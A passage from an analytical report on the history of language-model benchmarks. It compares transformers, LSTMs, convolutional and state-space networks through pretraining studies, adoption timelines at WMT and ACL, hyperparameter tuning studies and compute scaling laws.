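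GPT-2 set a record on Penn Treebank even though that benchmark also has unfamiliar formatting. Its marker for rare words is common in the benchmark but occurs only 26 times in the 40 billion bytes of WebText. The result suggests that the size of a benchmark's own training set matters more than its odd conventions.

Model size explains much of the improvement on every benchmark. Increasing GPT-2 from 117 million to 1,542 million parameters lowered its log-perplexity on WikiText-103 by 0.76, more than twice the 0.35 drop that came with the first transformer record. The smallest GPT-2 had a perplexity of 37.5 on that benchmark, about the same as the convolutional network of 2016, so pretraining on a huge corpus did not make a small transformer good at unfamiliar text.

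Overlap between WebText and the benchmarks probably explains little of GPT-2's performance. Radford and colleagues measured how many eight-word sequences from each test set also appear in WebText, and found 0.9% for Penn Treebank, 2.4% for WikiText-103 and 3.8% for One Billion Word. All three test sets overlap more with their own training text, by 13.2% in the case of One Billion Word.

### Pretraining other architectures

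Researchers later gave other architectures the kind of pretraining that had made transformers successful. In *Are Pre-trained Convolutions Better than Pre-trained Transformers?* (2021), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues compared a transformer similar to T5 with three convolutional networks. All four models had about 230 million parameters and were pretrained to fill in missing stretches of words in the same web text.

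Pretraining helped both transformers and convolutional networks. On film-review sentences, the transformer's accuracy rose from 78.4% to 92.1%, and one convolutional network's rose from 81.7% to 92.2%. After pretraining, the best convolutional network beat the transformer on six of seven classification datasets. However, most of the differences were small, and choosing the best of three convolutional networks gives that side an advantage. On one dataset with 359 test examples, the winning margin was about four answers.

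These datasets mostly require a judgment about a single piece of text. On MNLI, which requires comparing two sentences, convolutional networks scored about 75% and the transformer about 84%. On SQuAD, the convolutional networks had an F1 of about 70 and the transformer about 90. A convolution mixes only nearby words, so the convolutional networks had no good way to relate words in one sentence to words in the other.

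Tay and colleagues then added a single attention layer to the encoder, and the MNLI score rose to about 83%. Comparing two texts apparently requires some attention, but not a whole transformer. The original convolutional networks already used some attention, because the decoder attended to the encoder. Tay and colleagues concluded that researchers should not confuse advances in pretraining with advances in architecture.

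Wang, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Pretraining Without Attention*, removed attention entirely and still matched BERT. Their network, BiGS, uses state-space layers, a type of recurrence in which each new state is a linear function of the old one:

$$x_k=\bar A x_{k-1}+\bar B u_k,\qquad y_k=\bar C x_k+\bar D u_k$$

Here $u_k$ is the input at position $k$, $x_k$ is the hidden state and $y_k$ is the output. Unlike an LSTM, this version has no gates that depend on the previous state. Substituting each state into the next gives

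$$y_k=\bar D u_k+\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\bar C\bar A^{\,j}\bar B\,u_{k-j}$$

The weights $\bar C\bar A^{\,j}\bar B$ don't depend on the text, so a computer can compute them once and then process all positions in parallel. BiGS uses one such layer in each direction and multiplies their results, which lets information from the left and right interact.

Wang and colleagues trained four combinations of about 350 million parameters each. These are average GLUE scores on development data, without WNLI, after pretraining on 11 billion tokens:

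| Design of each layer | Attention | State-space |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer layout | 83.3 (BERT) | 77.2 |
| Gated layout | 81.8 | 83.3 (BiGS) |

Attention scored 6.1 points higher than the state-space version in the standard layout, but 1.5 points lower in the gated layout. Its effect therefore depends on the rest of the network, and a single figure for it means little on its own. The pattern was the same with 29 billion training tokens, and BERT and BiGS tied again at 84.8.

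After full training on 97 billion tokens, BiGS scored 83.0 on the GLUE test, matching BERT-Large with the same improvement to fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues list the original BERT-Large at 79.6, but this appears to be BERT-Base's average, since the task scores in the original BERT-Large's row average about 82.0.

The state-space network in the standard layout had a similar pretraining loss to the gated version but scored about six points lower on GLUE. Models with similar perplexity can therefore differ in how well they adapt to tasks. This is another reason to be cautious about Peters and colleagues' comparison, which matched the models by perplexity.

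BiGS does not show that an LSTM could have matched BERT in 2018, because it relies on state-space methods developed several years later and, like the transformer, can be trained in parallel. Wang and colleagues write that earlier pretrained recurrent networks gained less from additional data and computation than transformers did. They cite a 2019 attempt to apply the best practices from transformer pretraining to recurrent networks, which did not close the gap.

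### The cost of pretraining

Wang and colleagues ask whether attention became central to pretraining because of what it helps a network learn or because it was computationally convenient. Most of the experiments above can't distinguish between these explanations because they hold the amount of pretraining fixed, whereas a laboratory with a fixed budget could do more pretraining with a transformer than with an LSTM.

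Let $S(a,n)$ be the score of architecture $a$ after an amount of pretraining $n$, and let $n_T$ and $n_L$ be the amounts that the same budget buys for a transformer and an LSTM. The full difference is

$$S(T,n_T)-S(L,n_L)=\big[S(T,n_T)-S(L,n_T)\big]+\big[S(L,n_T)-S(L,n_L)\big]$$

The first bracket is the gain from the architecture at equal pretraining. GPT's 5.6-point drop with an LSTM estimates this gain, but the estimate is probably too high because the LSTM was so small. The second bracket is the gain from the additional pretraining that the architecture makes practical. Experiments that train both networks on the same text don't measure this second gain, and on a leaderboard it looks like an effect of pretraining.

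To estimate the second bracket's size roughly, suppose an LSTM takes about three times as long to pretrain as a transformer, in line with the speeds Peters and colleagues measured. In the BiGS experiments, training on 2.6 times as much text raised both BERT and BiGS by 1.5 points. Going from BERT-Base to BERT-Large, which has about three times the parameters, gained 2.5 points. A threefold advantage in training time would then add roughly 1.5 to 2.5 GLUE points.

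That estimate could be too low or too high. Peters and colleagues measured the speed of finished models, not of training, and RNMT+, the recurrent translation system, needed only about twice the GPU time of a transformer. An LSTM might also gain less from extra pretraining than these networks did. On the other hand, time limits training as well as budget. An LSTM may take months to finish a run that a transformer can spread over many more processors, and a laboratory may never start such a run.

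## How quickly researchers took up the transformer

Translation researchers took up the transformer within about a year of its publication. Language modelers took 14 or 15 months to set their first records with it, and LSTMs stayed prominent in NLP papers until 2019. These delays affect the benchmark trends, because the transformer could raise scores on a benchmark only after someone used it there.

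Vaswani and colleagues published their paper in June 2017 and released the code the same month in a Google library called Tensor2Tensor, so other teams didn't have to rebuild the model from its description. The model was still a translation system, with both an encoder and a decoder.

In January 2018, Liu, Saleh and colleagues, also at Google, simplified this design in *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences*. They wanted a model that could write an encyclopedia article from web pages about its subject. They dropped the encoder, joined the web pages and the article into one long text, and trained the decoder to predict each token from the ones before it. This made it a language model built from transformer layers, and GPT used the same layout five months later.

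| Date | Step | Months since publication |
|---|---|---|
| Jun 2017 | Transformer paper and code | 0 |
| Jan 2018 | Decoder-only transformer | 7 |
| Jun 2018 | GPT | 12 |
| Aug 2018 | First character-level records (enwik8, text8) | 14 |
| Sep 2018 | First word-level records (WikiText-103, One Billion Word) | 15 |
| Oct 2018 | BERT | 16 |

In translation there was no such wait, because the paper that introduced the transformer also reported its first records.

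### Systems entered in the translation workshops

The best counts come from WMT, the annual translation workshop, where teams translate the same news stories and describe their methods. *Why don't people use character-level machine translation?* (2021) points out that these teams care more about translation quality than about new ideas. Their choices are therefore a good guide to what experienced researchers thought worked.

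The transformer's share in 2017 was effectively zero. The WMT17 organizers' announcement, *Shared Task*, set a deadline of May 8, a month before the transformer paper appeared. *The University of Edinburgh's Neural MT Systems for WMT17* (Sennrich, Birch and colleagues, 2017) and *SYSTRAN Purely Neural MT Engines for WMT2017* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2017) both describe recurrent systems with attention.

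A year later most teams had switched to the transformer. The table classifies the system descriptions in Bojar, Federmann and colleagues' *Findings of the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT18)* (2018) and Barrault, Bojar and colleagues' *Findings of the 2019 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT19)* (2019). The 2019 column covers only the first 32 entries in a roughly alphabetical list.

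| Design | 2018 (all 35 teams) | 2019 (32 entries) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 19 | 21 |
| Transformer combined with recurrent models | 4 | 0 |
| Recurrent only | 2 | 1 |
| Phrase-based or rule-based | 2 | 2 |
| Unclear or not stated | 8 | 8 |

Among teams that named a neural design, 23 of 25 used a transformer in 2018, as did 21 of 22 in the 2019 sample. Popescu-Belis (2019), in *Context in Neural Machine Translation*, slightly overstated the shift by writing that virtually all the 2018 systems used the transformer. Edinburgh, for example, combined transformers with recurrent networks for Estonian and Finnish but used only recurrent networks for its other languages.

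Researchers switched quickly partly because a transformer could replace a recurrent network without much change to the rest of the system. Junczys-Dowmunt (2018), in *Microsoft's Submission to the WMT2018 News Translation Task*, reproduced most of Edinburgh's 2017 English–German system and then replaced the recurrent network with a transformer. On the 2017 test set, a single recurrent model scored 27.7 BLEU, the base transformer 28.8 and the big transformer 30.0. Edinburgh's method of averaging four recurrent models and reranking their translations with four more scored 28.7, about the same as one base transformer.

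Translation researchers had also put little time into recurrent networks. According to Popescu-Belis, neural systems were not shown to beat phrase-based ones until the 2016 workshop. By January 2019, most translation toolkits included the transformer.

### Mentions in conference papers

Counts from NLP papers in general show a slower change. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Academic Influence of Algorithms by Co-occurrence Network*, extracted algorithm names from papers at ACL, a leading NLP conference, and linked any two that appeared in the same paper. The LSTM was the most central algorithm in this network every year from 2017 to 2019, on all four of their measures, though its scores began to fall in 2019. BERT replaced it in 2020.

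*Revealing the Technology Development of Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Zhang and Wang, 2026) applied a similar method to papers from three conferences. It scored each technology by how many standard deviations its links to other technologies were above the average. The transformer's score rose year by year to a peak of 34.7, while the LSTM's peaked at 28.8 and was falling by the end of 2019.

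These studies probably make the switch look slower than it was. A paper that introduces a transformer and compares it with an LSTM mentions both, so new papers are still linked to the LSTM after researchers stop building on it. Conference papers also appear months after the experiments they describe.

Counts based on abstracts are less affected by passing mentions, but the available count compares only 2017 and 2021. In *D3*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2022) found that 90 ACL abstracts in 2021 contained "bert" and 64 contained "transformers". Both terms were rare in 2017, and "lstm" and "recurrent" had become less common by 2021. The figures don't show when between those years the change happened.

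Use of the well-known pretrained models kept growing long after that. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* (2024) reports that 35% of papers at ACL 2020 and 84% at another NLP conference in late 2023 named at least one model from a list of language models. The transformer was no longer new by then, so this growth mostly reflects how useful pretraining had become.

### Reasons for the delay

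Memory was a serious obstacle for long texts. Self-attention computes a weight for every pair of positions, and training normally stores these weights for the backward pass. With eight attention heads and four bytes per number, the weights for one text of $n$ tokens take up

$$8\times 4\times n^2\ \text{bytes per layer}$$

The attention weights in one layer take up 8 megabytes for 500 tokens, about 0.5 gigabytes for 4,000 tokens and about 3.9 gigabytes for 11,000 tokens. At 11,000 tokens, six layers would need 23 gigabytes for the attention weights alone. An LSTM's memory use grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

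Liu and colleagues ran into this limit with their decoder-only model, which could train on texts of up to 4,000 tokens before it filled a 16-gigabyte GPU. To reach 11,000 tokens, they restricted attention to short blocks in some layers and merged neighboring keys and values in others, which left fewer pairs to compare.

Memory also limited the size of translation models. At the 2018 workshop, a team from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology saved memory by recalculating intermediate results during the backward pass instead of storing them. This let them fit a model four times as large on one GPU, which improved their score by 1.2 BLEU.

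Transformers were also harder to train with settings meant for LSTMs. Vaswani and colleagues used a "warm-up", in which the learning rate starts near zero, rises for the first 4,000 updates and then slowly falls:

$$\text{rate}=d^{-0.5}\cdot\min\left(\text{step}^{-0.5},\ \text{step}\cdot 4000^{-1.5}\right)$$

For vectors of length $d=512$, the learning rate peaks at about 0.0007. Chen and colleagues found in their translation experiments that synchronous training worked only with a warm-up, and that the big transformer became unstable when trained asynchronously. A team that put a transformer into its existing LSTM training program could easily have concluded that the architecture didn't work.

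Researchers had less reason to try transformers on small benchmarks such as Penn Treebank, where faster training mattered little. In translation, however, some teams used transformers even when they had little data. For English–Turkish, which had only about 208,000 sentence pairs, RWTH Aachen used a transformer with strong dropout and a million additional machine-translated pairs. For Gujarati–English in 2019, another language pair with little data, IIIT Hyderabad started with an LSTM and switched to a transformer after getting better results from it.

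Existing code probably slowed some teams too. LMU Munich entered the 2018 workshop with the same kind of shallow recurrent system as the year before, built with the same toolkit, and moved to transformers in 2019. Some of the demand for recurrent networks came from outside translation. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), a test suite for comparing the speed of AI hardware, still included GNMT to represent recurrent applications, even though GNMT was less accurate than the transformer.

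It is unclear how much each obstacle contributed. Some of the delay in language modeling also came from the time needed to develop new techniques rather than from reluctance. The first transformers to set word-level records relied on adaptive inputs, and the first to set character-level records relied on auxiliary losses, neither of which was part of the 2017 transformer.

### How adoption affects averages and records

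Slow adoption has different effects on the average published score and on the record. Suppose a new method lowers log-perplexity by a fixed $\Delta=0.30$ for any team that uses it. Everything else keeps improving at the old rate of $r=0.10$ a year. The method's share of new papers, $s(t)$, rises steadily from 0 to 100% over 18 months. The average score in new papers is then

$$\bar L(t)=\bar L_0-r\,t-\Delta\,s(t)$$

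During those 18 months, the average falls by $0.10+0.30/1.5=0.30$ a year, three times the old rate. It then goes back to falling by 0.10 a year, so the trend has two bends but no jump. An analyst whose data ended before the second bend might mistake the temporary speed-up for a lasting one.

The record depends only on the best team. If the first entry from a team strong enough to compete for it arrives at time $t_1$, the record is

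$$L^*(t)=\begin{cases}L^*_0-r\,t & t<t_1\\ L^*_0-r\,t-\Delta & t\ge t_1\end{cases}$$

If that entry comes after nine months, the record drops at once from 3.725 to 3.425, equal to three years of prior progress. If the team had waited 15 months, the drop would have come later but been just as large. The last column of this table shows a different case, in which the method itself improves after its release.

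| Months since release | Share of new papers | Average score | Record, fixed method | Record, improving method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.80 |
| 6 | 33% | 3.85 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 12 | 67% | 3.70 | 3.40 | 3.60 |
| 18 | 100% | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.45 |
| 24 | 100% | 3.50 | 3.30 | 3.30 |

Delay can change the jump a little under other assumptions. If a team 0.20 behind the record adopts the method first, the record falls by 0.10, then by another 0.20 when the leading team follows. The jump can also shrink if recurrent models improve during the wait in ways that don't help the new method. Nine months of such progress would reduce it from 0.30 to 0.225. In both cases the record still moves in clear steps, so slow adoption alone doesn't produce a smooth curve.

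If the method improves gradually, the record can start to fall faster without a jump. In the last column, the new method starts out 0.10 worse than the best recurrent model and gains 0.20 a year on it. Strong teams try each new version, so adoption is not delayed. The new method catches up after six months, and from then on the record falls by 0.30 a year in small steps. After two years the record reaches 3.30, the same as in the fixed case.

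### Improvements after the transformer's release

The transformer improved after its release. At the 2018 workshop, the NiuTrans team gained 2.3 to 3.8 BLEU over its own base transformer. Its changes included larger feed-forward layers, different dropout and an encoding of the distance between words. But part of the gain came from averaging up to 15 models and reranking the results, which would have helped recurrent systems too. Alibaba also added several newer variants of attention to its system.

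These gains are at least as large as the original transformer's 2.0-point lead over the best earlier English–German ensemble, although the test sets and language pairs differ. They did not make that first jump more gradual, because the original transformer had already set the record and later improvements could only add to its lead.

In language modeling, much of the improvement came before transformers held any records. On WikiText-103, a good part of the first transformer record came from adaptive inputs.

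Researchers had been improving the transformer for 15 months when that record came in September 2018, so part of the jump on that benchmark is gradual progress that earlier records had not shown.

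## Tuned LSTMs and transformers compared as scale grows

Most benchmark tables compare networks that different teams tuned with different amounts of care. When researchers tuned several recurrent designs equally well, most of the published differences between them shrank or reversed. The transformer's lead over the LSTM held up better, and on large text datasets that lead grew with context length and training compute. But a recent redesign of the LSTM beat transformers at equal compute, so recurrence alone can't explain why LSTMs fell behind.

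### Automated tuning of recurrent networks

In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom compared the LSTM with two newer recurrent designs. One, the recurrent highway network, applies several processing steps to each word before moving to the next. The other, the NAS cell, came from an automated search through thousands of candidates. Both had beaten LSTMs on Penn Treebank in the papers that introduced them.

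Melis, Dyer and Blunsom gave each design the same number of parameters and used Google Vizier, a program that searches for good settings, to choose the learning rate, a penalty on large weights, three or four dropout rates, and the share of parameters that went into word vectors. Vizier trains a network, records its validation score, and uses all the scores so far to predict which untried settings are most likely to do better. The search for the best LSTM took about 1,500 trials.

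The first column of this table gives the best earlier Penn Treebank perplexity for each design at a similar size. The other columns give scores after tuning, for models with 24 million parameters on the word-level corpora and 46 million on enwik8.

| Design | Penn Treebank, earlier | Penn Treebank, tuned | WikiText-2, tuned | enwik8, tuned (bits per character) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 | 1.30 |
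| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 | 1.30 |
| NAS cell | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 | 1.33 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last place to first. The new set-up lowered its log-perplexity by 0.17, compared with 0.05 for the highway network and 0.07 for the NAS cell. This is probably because researchers tune their own invention while they develop it, but often copy the baseline's settings from an older paper. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom couldn't rule out that their set-up somehow favored LSTMs, but AWD-LSTM, which Merity and colleagues developed independently, supports their result.

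Reusing settings tuned on one corpus can hurt results on another, even when the two are similar. An LSTM with the settings Vizier had chosen for Penn Treebank scored 76.3 on WikiText-2, compared with 65.9 after tuning on WikiText-2 itself. That difference is larger than the gap between the tuned LSTM and the tuned highway network.

Few teams could do this much tuning. Most settings close to the best ones gave a perplexity within 3 points of the best score, but results worsened quickly further away. A grid with five values for each of six settings would need $5^6=15{,}625$ trials to cover the same range. (The paper puts it at nearly 8,000, which is $6^5$.) Retraining the best models with different random starting weights also changed perplexity by about 0.4 on Penn Treebank, so the researchers treated only gaps of at least 1.0 as reliable.

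On small corpora, a poorly tuned LSTM baseline could easily create a gap of 0.15 in log-perplexity unrelated to architecture. The first transformer to set the record on WikiText-103 improved it by 0.35 and beat an LSTM that Rae and colleagues had chosen from 96 configurations, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain all of the gain. Also, most of the settings above control regularization, which matters less on larger corpora, and the three tuned designs nearly tied on enwik8.

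Even so, well-tuned recurrent models could still improve. Melis and colleagues tuned the Mogrifier LSTM by the same method in 2019. In *Circling Back to Recurrent Models of Language*, later changes to training lowered its enwik8 score at 48 million parameters from 1.146 to 1.094 bits per character, or to 0.969 with dynamic evaluation. The 12-layer Transformer-XL had scored 1.06 in 2019, or 1.01 with dynamic evaluation, so the newer Mogrifier beat it only when both used dynamic evaluation. A fair comparison would also give the transformer three more years of improvements.

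### A 2003 network with modern training

An older design shows how much of the progress in language modeling came from general improvements to neural networks. Sun and Iyyer (2021), in *Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models*, updated a network that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had introduced in 2003. It has neither recurrence nor attention. It joins the vectors of the last $k$ words end to end and passes them through one layer:

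$$z=\tanh\left(W\,[x_{t-k};\dots;x_{t-1}]\right)$$

The output layer then predicts the next word from $z$. Sun and Iyyer extended the original window from five words to 15, used up to 16 layers, and added a crude summary of earlier text, a learned weighted average of the older word vectors. They also used standard techniques from the 2010s, including residual connections and the Adam optimizer, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

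These are validation perplexities on WikiText-103:

| Version | Parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 design | 32M | 216.0 |
| 2003 design, enlarged | 221M | 128.2 |
| Updated, 1 layer | 123M | 52.8 |
| Updated, 4 layers | 128M | 38.3 |
| Updated, 16 layers | 148M | 31.7 |
| 16 layers, without the summary of earlier text | 146M | 41.9 |
| 16 layers, without Adam | 148M | 418.5 |
| 16 layers, without residual connections | 148M | 660.0 |
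| Transformer, 16 layers | 148M | 25.0 |

Updating the 2003 network closed 89% of the gap between it and the transformer, measured on a log scale. Adding layers did not help without residual connections, which date from 2015, so the network could not have reached this score in 2003 even with enough computing power.

On test text, the updated network scored 32.9, nearly the same as the 33.0 of the partly recurrent QRNN that had led the plain scores in March 2018. It used more computing power: Sun and Iyyer trained it for 32 hours on four GPUs, while the QRNN had taken 12 hours on one. But the tie suggests that recurrent models on WikiText-103 were still far from the best that 2018 methods allowed. Since a network with a 15-word window and a rough average did as well, the QRNN seems to have gained little from its ability to carry information further.

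The transformer's remaining lead came from its use of distant text. When Sun and Iyyer limited both networks to fewer than 20 words of context, the updated 2003 design did better than the transformer. With longer contexts, the updated design leveled off while the transformer kept improving. Sun and Iyyer also tested both networks on LAMBADA, where the target word depends on a wider passage. The transformer got 30.6% of the words right and the updated network 0.4%. On ordinary passages from the same source, the transformer got 35.8% and the updated network 30.5%.

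Sun and Iyyer did not update an LSTM in the same way. An LSTM can carry information much further than a fixed-window model can, so an updated one might have closed more of the gap.

### Power laws for LSTMs

Each of these comparisons uses one or two model sizes. If an architecture's advantage changes with scale, a comparison at one size can't show how large that advantage will be at another.

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how the loss of recurrent language models falls as training data grows. They trained LSTMs and recurrent highway networks on samples of the One Billion Word corpus, from 0.1% to 40% of the text, and searched for the best model size for each sample. The results followed a power law:

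$$L(m)=\alpha\,m^{-\beta}$$

Here $m$ is the amount of training text, $\alpha$ sets the height of the curve, and the scaling exponent $\beta$ sets how steeply loss falls. The curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The exponent was about 0.066, so each doubling of the data lowered the loss by 4.4%.

LSTMs and highway networks had almost the same exponent, despite their different structures. A four-layer LSTM had about 1.5% higher loss than a two-layer one at every data size but improved at the same rate. For character-level models, switching to Adam lowered loss by about 5% but hardly changed the slope. Two speech-recognition systems, one with attention and one without, also shared an exponent. Hestness and colleagues concluded that better architectures lower the loss curve without making it steeper. They suggested that researchers could test new designs on small datasets and expect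 the same percentage gain on large ones.

They published this in December 2017 and tested no transformers. If their rule also held for transformers, switching from LSTMs would produce a one-time jump in a benchmark trend, but the lead would not widen as data grew.

### Early and late positions in the text

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a large OpenAI study of transformers, also included LSTMs. It compared the two at equal parameter counts, excluding word vectors, after training both on an extended version of GPT-2's web text with a context of 1,024 tokens.

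The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as the transformers did, but they did worse on later tokens and fell further behind at larger sizes. The transformers' loss kept falling along a power law from the start of the context to the end.

This agrees with Sun and Iyyer's result, although their network was not recurrent. The first 100 positions make up less than a tenth of a 1,024-token text, so the average score mostly reflects later positions, where LSTMs do poorly. One Billion Word has only early positions, and the transformer's lead was smaller there.

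Kaplan and colleagues do not report how thoroughly they tuned the LSTMs, which were a small part of the study. Their exponent for data, 0.095 for transformers, is higher than the 0.066 that Hestness and colleagues reported for LSTMs, but the studies also used different corpora, vocabularies and training methods, and any of these could explain the gap.

For a transformer of a given size, the balance between depth and width had very little effect on performance. A network with six very wide layers had a loss within 3% of one with 48 narrower layers. A team could therefore enlarge a transformer without first finding the right balance, whereas adding layers to an LSTM sometimes made it worse.

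### The transformer's steeper curve

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether the transformer's lead grows with compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same web text with the same tokenizer. The single-layer LSTMs had 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters, and the transformers had 1.6 to 29 million.

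They tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture. At each of 11 sizes, they tried eight learning rates in short runs and estimated the best one, then fitted a curve to these estimates to choose the rate for every full run. They took most of the other LSTM settings from the 2017 tuning study but left out dropout, because the models saw too much text to memorize it. In a test with a small LSTM, removing dropout lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9.

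For each architecture, they took the lowest loss at each amount of compute, subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 nats that no model can get below, and fitted a power law to the rest:

$$L(C)-1.9=A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

| Architecture | Exponent $\alpha$ | Coefficient $A$ |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, one layer | 0.067 | 39.7 |
| Transformer with older components | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| Transformer with modern components | 0.093 | 86.2 |

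The transformers' exponents are much higher than the LSTM's, contrary to the rule Hestness and colleagues proposed. The "older" transformer lacks four changes that researchers adopted after 2017, such as a new way to encode word positions. Its exponent is almost as high as the modern version's, so a design close to the original already had a steeper curve than the LSTM.

Gundlach and colleagues express the transformer's lead as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an LSTM's training compute would have to grow to match the transformer. The gain was 7.9 at a loss of 3.4 above the floor and 29 at a loss of 2.5 above it. Models with these losses are weak by current standards, with perplexities of about 200 and 81 per token. When they extended the curves to the compute that notable models used in 2017, the gain was about 77, close to the 60 that Ho and colleagues had estimated from published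 results.

Only a small part of the gain came from later improvements to the transformer. Based on the fitted curves, the modern transformer was 1.33 times as efficient as the older one at the higher loss. Dividing the total gain of 7.9 by 1.33 leaves a factor of about six for the change from an LSTM to a transformer.

### How a small gap grows

The effect of different exponents is easiest to see by setting two power laws equal. Suppose an LSTM trained with compute $C_L$ has the same reducible loss (the loss above the floor) as a transformer trained with $C_T$:

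$$A_L\,C_L^{-a}=A_T\,C_T^{-b}$$

Solving for the ratio of the two amounts of compute gives

$$G=\frac{C_L}{C_T}=\left(\frac{A_L}{A_T}\right)^{1/b}C_L^{\,1-a/b}$$

If the exponents $a$ and $b$ are equal, the last factor is 1 and the gain $G$ is the same at every scale. With $a=0.067$ and $b=0.093$, $G$ grows in proportion to $C_L^{0.28}$, so it nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute increases tenfold.

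The rounded coefficients for the LSTM and the modern transformer give these values. They differ slightly from the published gains because of the rounding.

| LSTM's training compute (operations) | Reducible loss | Transformer's compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{16}$ | 3.36 | $1.4\times10^{15}$ | 7 |
| $10^{17}$ | 2.88 | $7.4\times10^{15}$ | 14 |
| $10^{18}$ | 2.47 | $3.9\times10^{16}$ | 26 |
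| $10^{20}$ | 1.81 | $1.1\times10^{18}$ | 94 |
| $10^{22}$ | 1.33 | $3.0\times10^{19}$ | 339 |

Choosing a transformer over an LSTM gives a modest but useful reduction in compute at $10^{16}$ operations, and by $10^{22}$ the reduction is so large that a laboratory testing both would rule out LSTMs. On the same curves, the two architectures tie at about $10^{13}$ operations and the LSTM is ahead below that, but that is far outside the range of the experiments.

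Because the exponents differ, a single switch from LSTMs to transformers would also have a lasting effect on the slope of the loss trend, even if nobody improved the transformer after 2017. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, reducible loss would fall by about 9% a year with LSTMs and 12% with transformers.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a LessWrong post revised in February 2026, makes a similar point about estimates of algorithmic progress. Suppose transformers were $N$ times as efficient as LSTMs at the scale of 2018 and $10N$ times as efficient at the scale of 2025. An analyst who measured progress against LSTMs would find a tenfold gain over those seven years, about 39% a year, even though the transformer itself had not changed.

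The steeper slope could show only slightly on the classic benchmarks, because their training sets have a fixed size and extra compute eventually brings overfitting or very small gains. A team can't usefully use 4.1 times as much compute each year on the 929,000 words of Penn Treebank. The slope should appear mainly in models such as GPT-2, which were trained on increasingly large collections of text.

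### How far the LSTM curve can stretch

The gain of 77 depends on extending curves from very small models. The largest LSTM took about $10^{17}$ operations to train, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The fitted curve reaches a loss of 2.5 above the floor at about eight times that many operations, so even the gain of 29 seems to involve some extrapolation.

The results are also very sensitive to the difference between the exponents. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the innovations they considered made training 3,360 times as efficient at 2023 levels of compute. When they changed the difference by 25% in either direction and held the LSTM's loss at its measured value for $10^{16}$ operations, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they held the coefficient fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, though that method also changes the losses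 in the range they had measured. Changing the assumed loss floor affected the estimate much less.

Their LSTM may also have been a poor candidate for scaling. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so with 384 units the table of word vectors has

$$50{,}257\times384\approx19.3\text{ million}$$

parameters. That leaves only about 1.2 million of the largest LSTM's 20.5 million for the recurrent layer. The output layer compares each prediction with the whole table, so most of the model's arithmetic went there. The largest transformer had about 16 million parameters in its layers. It also became deeper as it became wider, while the LSTM always had one layer.

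Gundlach and colleagues tried two layers, which gave a higher loss at every size and a lower exponent. But their list of LSTM settings includes neither residual connections, which deep recurrent translation systems relied on, nor a projection that lets the word vectors be shorter than the hidden state. The 2017 tuning study found that such a projection lowered some LSTMs' perplexity by 10 to 18 points on WikiText-2. A better way of enlarging LSTMs could therefore give a higher exponent. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they found very little research on scaling LSTMs, and that thorough tuning at every size might change the result.

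The context lengths used in training could bias the comparison either way. Training sequences of only 128 tokens gave the transformer little chance to benefit from long context. But the LSTM's training signal traveled back only 32 tokens, which made it hard to learn longer dependencies.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, put the transformer's gain at 20 to 50, which looks like independent support. They did not train any LSTMs, however. They divided the training costs that Vaswani and colleagues had estimated for translation systems:

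$$\frac{7.7\times10^{19}}{3.3\times10^{18}}\approx23,\qquad\frac{1.2\times10^{21}}{2.3\times10^{19}}\approx52$$

Both numerators are the training compute for an eight-model ensemble of ConvS2S, which is convolutional rather than recurrent. The first is for the English–German ensemble, although Sanderson and colleagues describe it as being for an English–French model. A large part of both ratios therefore comes from training eight models instead of one. For a single GNMT model on English–German, the ratio is seven, and Hernandez and Brown's comparison with GNMT at equal quality gave nine.

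Sanderson and colleagues also distinguish between innovations that help at every scale and those that help only with a lot of compute. They tested this distinction on transformers with about 50 and 110 million parameters. Two changes to attention reduced training efficiency to 0.67 and 0.52 times the baseline in the smaller model, but only to 0.93 and 0.96 times in the larger one. The final losses in the same table imply that both changes slightly helped the larger model, so the exact efficiency figures are doubtful. Still, the pattern suggests that small experiments alone can be misleading about a new architecture.

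The recurrent translation system RNMT+ needed only about twice the big transformer's GPU time to match it, which is harder to reconcile with a 77-fold gain. RNMT+ had many layers, residual connections and attention, whereas Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM had none of these. SHA-RNN, which also combined recurrence with attention, did well on enwik8. The very large gains therefore seem to apply to plain LSTMs, not to every network with a recurrent layer.

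### A recurrent network that outperforms transformers

The strongest evidence against blaming recurrence comes from xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM from the group of Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the original. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared it with transformers in 672 training runs, using models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters. Each run used between $2.8\times10^{18}$ and $8.5\times10^{22}$ operations. Even the smallest run used more compute than any LSTM in the study by Gundlach and colleagues.

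The models in this study use a layer called mLSTM, which replaces the LSTM's memory vector with a matrix $C_t$. In simplified form,

$$C_t=f_t\,C_{t-1}+i_t\,v_t k_t^{\top},\qquad h_t=o_t\odot(C_t q_t)$$

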